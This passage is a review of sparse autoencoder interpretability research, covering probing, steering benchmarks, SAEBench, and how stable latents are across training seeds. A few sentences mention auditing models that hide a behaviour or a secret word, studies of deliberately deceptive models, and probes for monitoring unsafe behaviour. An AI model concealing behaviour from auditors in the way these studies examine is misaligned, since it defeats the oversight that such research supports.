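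The dictionaries did help expose flaws in the data, a benefit the scores don't reflect. In an early version of the experiment, a latent for question marks separated the two groups well, which led the team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers used such clues to clean their data, and the linear probe benefited from the cleaning too.

This, together with other teams' negative results, led the DeepMind group to give basic SAE research a lower priority, at least for a while. Smith and colleagues wrote that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and they turned to other work, such as studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. They still expected to keep using SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour.

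### A hundred other detection tasks

Harmful intent might be a bad concept for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or an athlete plays basketball. It uses Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeats the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

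For each task, they selected the latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a simple classifier, or SAE probe, on those. They compared this with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. They mainly wanted to know whether having SAE probes available would help a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and then applies it to new examples. With plenty of balanced data, this person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new examples would be slightly worse than without SAE probes.

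The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or giving up to half the examples the wrong label. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions. They also tended to do worse on eight tasks in which the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One latent, for instance, detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

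Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas most probing studies use only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes performed best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that also used the whole prompt, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes with baselines that did not.

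### Steering towards 500 concepts

For changing a model's behaviour, the relevant alternatives to SAEs are prompting and fine-tuning. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them written by GPT-4o-mini to include the concept. By the paper's figures, these examples cost less than a cent per concept, so SAEs save little money here by needing no labelled data.

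To measure steering, a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and reading fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the whole score is zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets no credit. The table gives averages over two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

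| Method | What it does | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
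| Linear probe | Learns a direction that separates the examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, using the labels | Uses the latent whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the examples | Uses the latent that best separates the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The labels caused much of the SAEs' poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to pick latents, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This doesn't show that the dictionary captured anything deep, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

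Better selection did not improve steering, and prompting scored more than five times as high as either version of the SAE. However, the linear probe, a simple method that was among the best at detection, was worse than the SAEs at steering.

### Choosing latents by what they do

A latent can respond reliably to a concept in the text without much influence on what the model writes next. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a latent that responds to the word "primary". Raising this latent slightly had no visible effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school". Raising a latent that promotes the word "hair", by contrast, made the model write coherent sentences about a girl's hair.

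To find useful latents, they amplify each one while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They first list the 20 tokens that the latent's direction most favours, then see how likely the model has become to write the best-placed of them:

output score = (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without steering

Here p is that token's probability and r is its rank among the V tokens in the vocabulary. If a token had almost no chance before steering and ranks first with a probability of 0.8 afterward, the latent scores about 0.8. The test needs one short run of the model per latent and no labelled data.

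On AxBench's concepts, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 steered Gemma 2 9B much better than Wu and colleagues had reported. The average steering score rose from 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA scored about 0.6 at both layers, and prompting scored more than 1.

The selection rule accounts for only part of this gain. Without any filter, Arad and colleagues already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, so something else in their set-up must have helped. The filter raised the first score by 86% and the second by 21%. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that no suitable latent exists.

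Later work has found better ways to select latents. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, choose latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token. Across three models, this improved steering by an average of 52.5% compared with selecting by output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a linear probe tend to steer about equally well. This suggests a concept can be split among several latents, so using only the highest-ranked ones misses some of it.

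Wang and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries with better labels are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs and compared every pair. The correlation between interpretability and steering scores was about 0.30, so the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when they kept only the latents that steer well. A latent's label score on Neuronpedia is therefore a poor guide to whether it can steer the model.

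*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports the most favourable steering result for public dictionaries. Jørgensen and Hansen matched Gemma Scope latents to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of asking a language model for labels. For several forums, the matched latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA. Adding Arad and colleagues' output score helped only modestly. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches and dropped rare tags, so their result shows that the dictionaries contain some good steering latents, not that they contain one for any given concept. Prompting still did better, and they describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model.

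### Do the latents match the model's own concepts?

A dictionary that is a poor monitor could still accurately describe how a model represents things. Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial data for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE on this data, giving each 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity.

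In the more realistic version, some directions appeared in one activation in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including JumpReLU (the type in Gemma Scope), recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. TopK (the type in Llama Scope) recovered 43%. Almost all the directions the SAEs found were among the most common.

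These numbers depend heavily on the setup. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. Real features also occur together in patterns, and the artificial ones did not. Still, the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct latents, because with so many directions in so small a space, different combinations can add up to nearly the same activation.

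The researchers then compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with versions in which part of the network stayed random or close to its random starting point. In the first version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. In the third, the decoder's directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows averages over three training runs for one SAE type at layer 12. Concept detection uses a single latent. The editing test measures whether a researcher can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

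| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection (accuracy) | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The third version's labels were also nearly as accurate as the ordinary SAE's, at 0.88 against 0.90. The paper's main claim, that random baselines match trained SAEs, relies on choosing the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches them on every measure. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

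The baselines are also less random than they sound, because each can still learn through the part that isn't fixed. Even in the restricted decoder, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a real concept at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, when the researchers raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. They present their results as a criticism of the standard tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

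### The argument for discovery

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that the negative studies tested dictionaries on the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, the researcher starts with a known concept, such as whether a text mentions dogs. Discovery means finding the concept, for example by asking what makes people click on a headline. The answer may be as familiar as surprise, and is unknown only in the sense that the researcher could not have named it beforehand.

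They give two reasons why dictionaries should be better at discovery. The first is that a dictionary supplies a list of candidate concepts, which probes and prompts do not. The second is that even unreliable latents can help with discovery. Suppose a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks. A researcher can check this by marking all the headlines about protests and counting the clicks, without using the latent again. A latent that misses half of those headlines can still suggest the idea, though it would make a bad monitor.

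The best evidence is an earlier study by Movva and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues summarise. Movva's team took texts such as news headlines and speeches in the US Congress, and trained an SAE on their embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. They selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks or the speaker's party, and had a language model label them. They compared the resulting hypotheses with those from four alternatives: the same method without an SAE, topic models, counts of short phrases, and asking a language model directly. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and raters found them more helpful.

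This is a proper comparison on a discovery task, but it differs considerably from the intended use of public dictionaries. The researchers trained their own SAE to learn about headlines and speeches, whereas a safety researcher would use a released one to learn about a model. Movva led this study and also co-led the position paper with Peng.

Peng and colleagues' other examples are closer to safety, but don't include a test of whether a simpler method would have led to the same findings. In one, researchers applied SAEs to the human ratings that developers use to train chat models, and found that raters often preferred toxic answers. In another, Anthropic's researchers found that a model writing a couplet had selected the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line. They got good evidence for this by changing the model's activations.

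### Does the distinction explain the record?

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the detection and steering results fairly well, but it fits the auditing studies less well. Investigators did not know which behaviour a model was hiding in AuditBench, or what the secret word was in the Taboo experiments. Both were discovery tasks, and in both the dictionary did worse than methods that needed no access to activations.

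The evidence is less clear when the discovery is a flaw in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from about 25% of the labels. In a dataset for telling AI-written text from human writing, one of the best latents was for punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

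An ordinary classifier trained on raw activations could have revealed both flaws. Many of the CoLA sentences where its output differed from the label really were ungrammatical. When the researchers ran the other classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they tried this after learning from the dictionary what to look for, so the test wasn't blind. A classifier also gives a researcher only one direction to interpret, while a dictionary separates several possible causes. Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed their question-mark problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand.

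The known-concept results also have exceptions. On mislabeled CoLA sentences, the grammar latent was more accurate than the classifiers, presumably because only the classifiers had learned from the wrong labels.

In the successful cases, the researchers had an outcome to sort the latents by. Movva's team knew how many clicks each headline had received, and the researchers who debugged datasets knew which group each text belonged to, so they could reduce thousands of latents to a handful worth reading. The agent in AuditBench had only the strongest latents on a set of generic prompts, with nothing to show which ones mattered. If this explanation is right, a dictionary should be most useful to an auditor who already has two sets of transcripts to compare, such as one in which a model misbehaved and one in which it didn't. Nobody appears to have tested a dictionary against a simpler method in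 that situation, with the same transcripts and the same amount of time for both.

Such a comparison can also work when the model of interest has no dictionary. Smith and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants to understand a dataset can run it through Gemma 2 and examine its latents, even if they will later use the data to train a probe on a larger model.

Missing latents also limit discovery, because an auditor can check and reject a misleading latent but can't investigate one that the dictionary lacks. In the artificial data, SAEs missed mainly the rare directions, and a dangerous hidden behaviour may well be rare in the text that an SAE trains on.

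### Negative results from public dictionaries

Much of this criticism was possible because the dictionaries were public. Wu and colleagues, at Stanford, used Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia's labels. They stopped at the 9-billion-parameter model because nobody had published labels for the 27-billion one. Kantamneni and colleagues tested dictionaries of many widths and sparsity levels without training them. The replies used the same resources. Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, could run their whole experiment for most forums within a day on one H100 machine.

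These tests also influenced DeepMind. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results were disappointing but would not have been enough to make them change course. They cited the studies by Kantamneni's and Wu's teams, and another on removing dangerous knowledge from models, as part of the reason they did. DeepMind had given its dictionaries away, and the resulting evidence helped it decide where to put its own researchers. Some of this evidence was not independent, because DeepMind's Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote Kantamneni's study. Wu's Stanford study had no DeepMind authors.

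The negative results also showed how well linear probes work. Smith and colleagues expect that developers could already use these probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

Public dictionaries were less useful to critics who wanted to study the training process. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained new SAEs for its random baselines, and each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100. Wang and colleagues trained all 90 of their SAEs themselves so they could vary design and sparsity separately.

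### Why DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind's March decision was about research into better SAEs and left room for using and sharing them, so publishing Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025 did not reverse it. Smith and colleagues also wanted other researchers to study the technique's limitations, which is far easier with good dictionaries to test.

Gemma Scope 2 also addresses a weakness that Smith and colleagues' experiment exposed. The original chat dictionaries were trained on a chat model's activations on ordinary web text, so their training data included none of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues found that further training on real chats helped, and they recommended starting from a base-model SAE, which DeepMind then did.

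Linear probes cannot do the job of the suite's transcoders, because a probe can show that information is present in a model but not how the model computed it. However, Smith and colleagues had also doubted that transcoders or crosscoders would transform the field soon. The team therefore seems to have released the suite in the hope that outside researchers would find uses for exploratory tools, though it no longer expected those tools to solve interpretability.

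## Do shared dictionaries make findings reproducible?

Shared dictionaries make it easy to repeat an analysis, but repeating it with the same dictionary doesn't show that the finding would hold after retraining. Two training runs that differ only in their random initialization can produce substantially different latents. In a test on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents matched between runs. Latents for common concepts tend to appear in every run, while those for rare concepts appear less consistently.

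A finding can be reproducible in three senses:

- Repetition: other researchers get the same result with the same model and the same dictionary.
- Retraining: the result comes back with a newly trained dictionary for the same model.
- Corroboration: a different method, such as a linear probe, leads to the same conclusion.

Anyone can repeat Ferrando and colleagues' work on unknown names, because the Gemma Scope dictionaries are public. But repeating it would not show whether a new dictionary for Gemma 2 would contain the same latents. A probe that separates known from unknown names would support the claim about the model even if the new dictionary lacked those latents.

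### Repeating an analysis

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that shuffling them leaves the SAE's output unchanged, provided that each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction move together. An index such as 12748 therefore identifies a latent only within one particular file. Once that file is public, anyone can use the index to find the same weights and direction and test a claim about that latent.

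Sharing a dictionary file is not always enough to make findings reproducible. When Alibaba trained Qwen-Scope, it left out tokens with extremely large activations but did not publish the cutoff. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan tested one of these dictionaries at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on all tokens was 1.02, slightly worse than always guessing the average activation. When they dropped the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, the FVU fell to 0.24. Three different cutoffs gave identical results at this layer, but at layer 30 the loosest cutoff removed no tokens. Two researchers could therefore get very different numbers from the same dictionary if only one knew about the filter.

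### SAEBench, a common yardstick

Researchers also need to measure dictionaries in the same way to compare them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides code for eight tests and reports results for more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Users can compare the results on Neuronpedia.

Until then, most researchers had judged a new design by how well it rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. That can be misleading. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent, which would achieve perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 and explain nothing. SAEBench keeps a reconstruction test, called loss recovered:

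loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If H is 2.5, H* is 2.65 and H₀ is 10, the score is (10 − 2.65) ÷ (10 − 2.5) = 0.98.

The other tests are closer to what researchers do with latents. They measure whether a single latent can detect a concept, how often narrow latents absorb a broad one, how well labels predict activations, and whether editing latents can change one fact or remove dangerous knowledge without other damage. Two more tests check whether a small group of latents captures a concept completely and separately from other concepts. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, such as one that predicts profession partly from gender. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures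 how much the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one category and checks that classifiers for other categories still work.

Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction at the same sparsity did not reliably improve results on the other tests. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one and trains each to rebuild the activation by itself. It was slightly worse at reconstruction but came out ahead on five of the eight tests, and its advantage grew with width.

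Some of the tests have turned out to be unreliable. Chanin (2026), who helped write the original benchmark, audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random choices within the test. When two dictionaries are tested once each, their scores must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be reliable at the usual 95% level, where s is the standard deviation of the test's scores across repeated runs. This threshold is small for label accuracy, at 0.016, but for TPP with 50 latents it is 0.083, close to the average score of 0.094.

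A more basic problem with SCR and TPP is that, with 500 latents removed, their scores fell as an SAE trained for longer, as if training made it worse. Chanin advises against using either metric. They accounted for two of the Matryoshka design's five wins, so the case for that design is weaker than it first looked, though the other three wins still stand.

Chanin then trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several tests, a different version scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each version once and picked the best on one of those tests would have been choosing largely by chance. The most dependable test was a version of concept detection that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study instead of the original five datasets.

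### Two training runs, different latents

Paulo and Belrose tested retraining directly. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, and changed only the seed that set the starting weights. They then matched the latents in three steps:

1. Pair the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, so that the average cosine similarity between the encoder weights of each pair is as high as possible. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing.
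2. Do the same with the decoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

SAEs trained with different seeds shared 30% of their latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B (131,000 latents per SAE) and 42% on Pythia-160M (32,000 latents per SAE). Training more SAEs increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

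The overlap fell as dictionaries became wider or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs that used the older ReLU activation with an L1 penalty. Earlier studies found more than 90% overlap for narrower SAEs of that kind on GPT-2. The large public suites mostly use TopK or JumpReLU, so the better reconstruction of newer designs may have come with some loss of stability.

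A dictionary can also score well long before its latents stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of text and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction and several other SAEBench scores were already close to the reference's, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A good SAEBench result is therefore weak evidence that a particular latent would reappear in another SAE.

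Training on more text only partly resolves the disagreement between runs. Ghosh and colleagues show theoretically that two runs will agree given enough data if there is only one best dictionary and training finds it, but in practice training can settle on many different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

### A published latent under a new seed

Paulo and Belrose give the numbers and labels of several latents from their two Pythia-160M runs, which lets readers follow individual cases. They chose these examples to show a range of outcomes, so the examples are not a typical sample. Each label is followed by its detection score.

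| Latent in run 1 | Its label | Partner in run 2 | Similarity | Partner's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1817 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | 66 | 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |
| 14931 | Percent signs after numbers (0.95) | 5456 | 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |
| 12314 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | 6024 | 0.10 | Characters inside longer words, often not English (0.56) |

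Suppose a paper had reported latent 1817 from the first run. A reader with the same file could look it up immediately. A reader with the second dictionary would find something unrelated at number 1817, but could search for the most similar direction and find latent 66, which does the same job. The finding therefore survives retraining under a different number.

A paper on latent 12314 would be harder to reproduce, because that latent's partner in the second dictionary responds to something else. Researchers could not have predicted this from the first dictionary, where the latent's label scored 0.87, well above the average of 0.72 for these dictionaries. Labels for shared latents tended to score higher, but many latents that appeared in only one run also had good labels.

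The missing latent does not prove that the model ignores country names in citations, because the second dictionary may spread the same information across several latents. A researcher could collect citations with and without country names, look for latents in the new dictionary that separate them, and train a linear probe on the same examples. If the probe works on new citations, the model has the information, and latent 12314 was one run's way of representing it. The researcher should collect fresh examples, because a probe trained on flawed data would reproduce the flaw, as Smith and colleagues found with question marks.

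### When the most important latents are the least stable

Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's predictions get worse when a latent is set to zero, then study the top of the list. In seven of ten models, Delisle and Tan found that these top latents were less likely than randomly chosen ones to have a match in another run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They counted a latent as shared if any decoder direction in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, a simpler rule than Paulo and Belrose's.

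The cause is a quirk of transformers called massive activations. At a few tokens, often the first in a text, a few numbers in the activation become enormous. These numbers, which the model uses to control attention, are so large that a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounts for most of the variation in the activations. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1's share ranged from 70% to 99.9%.

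An SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the first of three coordinates and the activation is (12, 0, 0). One run might learn the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with a value of 10. The second coordinates cancel, and the sum is (12, 0, 0). Another run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which reconstruct the activation equally well. The cosine similarity between any latent in one run and any latent in the other is only 0.36, so none of them match.

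The same example shows why these latents look important. Setting one of the first pair to zero leaves (6, −8, 0), which has half of the original signal and a large unwanted value that nothing cancels any more. Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent at right angles to PC1. This caused 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models where they highlight the result, so the top-ranked latents were mostly ones whose errors cancel.

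A single latent pointing along PC1 would need a value of only 12, whereas the pairs above need values totalling 20. TopK does not penalise large values, so it does not favour the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the values, the share of GPT-2's top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. SAEs with the older L1 penalty had recurrence rates of 95% to 100% in every model tested.

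The two Gemma 2 models did not have the problem. Of the top 50, 87% recurred in Gemma 2 2B and 92% in Gemma 2 9B. This is probably because PC1 is less dominant in these models, explaining 78% of the variance in 2B and 70% in 9B.

The result for GPT-2 depends partly on how one measures a latent's importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's positive values with other positive values it normally takes, instead of with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred. In Pythia-1.4B the figure was still only 27.5%. Their SAEs were small, with about 3,000 latents for GPT-2, so the exact rates may differ in large public suites.

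### A remedy, and a check of released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan propose two remedies. One, for new SAEs, is to subtract the PC1 part of each activation, train on what remains, and add the PC1 part back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the reconstruction error outside PC1, by as much as a third in one model.

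Without changing an existing dictionary, users can drop from the ranking every latent whose direction has a squared cosine similarity of 0.01 or more with PC1. This excludes at most 4% of the latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then recur. The new top latents are also somewhat more useful. In a test of whether editing five latents could switch a model between "is" and "are" at the right moments, success rose from zero to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

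Both remedies change which latents a researcher studies, but neither makes a dictionary as a whole much more stable. With PC1 removed, 44% to 68% of all latents recurred, about the same as before.

For dictionaries that others had released, Delisle and Tan checked a related problem. Since SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, a dominant PC1 makes the overall FVU look better than it should:

FVU outside PC1 ÷ overall FVU ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − PC1's share of the variance)

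If the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 99% of the variance, the error on everything else is about 100 times the reported figure. The median ratio of the error outside PC1 to the reported error was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, so their reported scores are mostly fair. It was 2.1 for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries tested, which were for Gemma 3 1B. One at layer 13 had an overall fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 12% but failed to reconstruct 27% of the variance outside PC1. The median for Qwen-Scope was 98.8. Removing the tokens with extreme activations lowered it to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers.

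This check covers only reconstruction. Testing whether the important latents in a released dictionary recur requires a second dictionary that differs only in its random seed, which most releases do not include.

### How much do unstable latents matter?

Stable latents, those that reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different seed, contribute most to a dictionary's overall performance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer.

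Unstable latents were active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still harmed both reconstruction and prediction far more. This is consistent with Delisle and Tan, who also found a weak positive relationship between importance and recurrence over the whole dictionary. The small group of latents at the very top of the ranking, where researchers look, is an exception to this relationship.

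Unstable latents also tended to respond to less interesting things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents. This is somewhat reassuring for safety researchers, although it does not guarantee that any given latent for deception is stable.

The individual directions of the unstable latents differed between runs, but each run's set occupied much the same region of activation space, so these latents are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues think runs often divide the same region differently. Findings about such a region, or about the combined effect of a group of latents, may therefore hold after retraining when findings about a single latent do not.

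Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Recurrence also distinguished dictionaries for randomly initialised models from those for trained models, which label scores had failed to do, so it is a useful additional check on a label. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and trained briefly from that set. The resulting SAE was much more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

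### A theory that predicts more stability

A more optimistic account comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Peng also co-led the position paper on using dictionaries for discovery. They start from the assumption that a model builds each representation f(x) from a fixed list of directions a₁, a₂ and so on:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + …

Only a few z values are above zero for each text. The paper proves that if the texts are varied enough, this list is unique in a strong sense. Any other list that describes every text exactly must either allow more active directions per text or contain at least as many directions in total. A shorter list would sometimes need at least twice as many active directions. The paper calls the concepts on the list atomic features.

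Their main result concerns dictionaries too small to hold the whole list. Let p be the share of texts in which a feature appears, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. A well-trained dictionary with m latents is guaranteed to recover a feature if

p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. As dictionaries grow, they should keep the common features they already had and add rarer ones. The guarantee can grow slowly. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many, though simulations suggest that real training does much better.

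Peng and colleagues tested this on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger ones, at the same similarity threshold of 0.7. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. For principal components, a simpler way to find directions in data, the match rate never exceeded 15%.

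Some broad latents disappeared as dictionaries grew, then returned in the largest ones. For example, latents for longer prefixes such as "ab" and "as" at first replaced a latent for words beginning with "a". The broad latents did not disappear when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so some apparent instability may come from setting the sparsity too strictly.

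These results conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's than they seem to. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or roughly 2% of the latents in the largest dictionary, and the experiment was not designed to show how many of the other latents would recur. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap in smaller dictionaries, and most of their very frequent latents appeared in all nine runs. Peng and colleagues also varied dictionary size and training data rather than the seed alone, and they did not test the internal activations of a chat model, which safety researchers usually study.

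If the theory is right, a latent's frequency is a rough guide to whether it will reappear in another dictionary. Latents that track language, topic or the format of a request would be more likely to reappear than latents for rare hidden behaviours, unless the developers add training text that brings those behaviours out.

### What outsiders can retrain

Private training data make instability harder to study. Anyone retraining a Gemma Scope dictionary has to use different text, which changes the data and the seed together. If a latent then fails to appear, either change could be the cause. With a public corpus such as FineWeb-Edu, which He and colleagues used for their Qwen3 dictionaries, another group can hold the data fixed and vary only the seed. The group also needs the order of the text, the filters and the training settings to do this exactly.

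DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite used the same seed. Similarities between dictionaries for neighbouring layers may therefore come partly from their shared starting point. Researchers also cannot use the suite to tell which latents depend on the seed.

Gemma Scope 2 partly fixes this. At four layers of each Gemma 3 model (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27-billion-parameter model), McDougall and colleagues included extra seeds for only one combination of width and sparsity. They did the same for transcoders at those layers, and for the crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. A researcher who finds an interesting latent in one of these dictionaries can look for it in the other seeds without training anything. Because the training data come from the same private source, this comparison also separates the effect of the seed from the effect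 of the text, which outsiders could not otherwise do.

The extra seeds cover only the chosen layers, and only one of the 12 combinations of width and sparsity available there. Outsiders have to train their own SAEs for other cases. By the earlier arithmetic for Gemma 2 9B, training a wide SAE for one layer with nine different seeds would cost about $1,100, including the activations they share. A developer already training a suite could publish how often each latent recurs across seeds, for a few layers, at modest extra cost.

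### Reliance on a few Gemma models

Much of the evidence about dictionaries comes from the same few models and layers. SAEBench, Chanin's audit and the main results of Ghosh and colleagues all rely heavily on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and most of the safety studies described earlier also used Gemma models. This overlap lets researchers compare results directly, and it makes a flaw that one group finds immediately relevant to others.

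Sharing dictionaries also means that many results are not independent. If five papers find the same latent in the same Gemma Scope dictionary, this confirms that the analysis is repeatable, but all five still rely on one training run, and an accident of that run would affect them all. Chopra's study of fine-tuning has shown how much can depend on the choice of dictionary.

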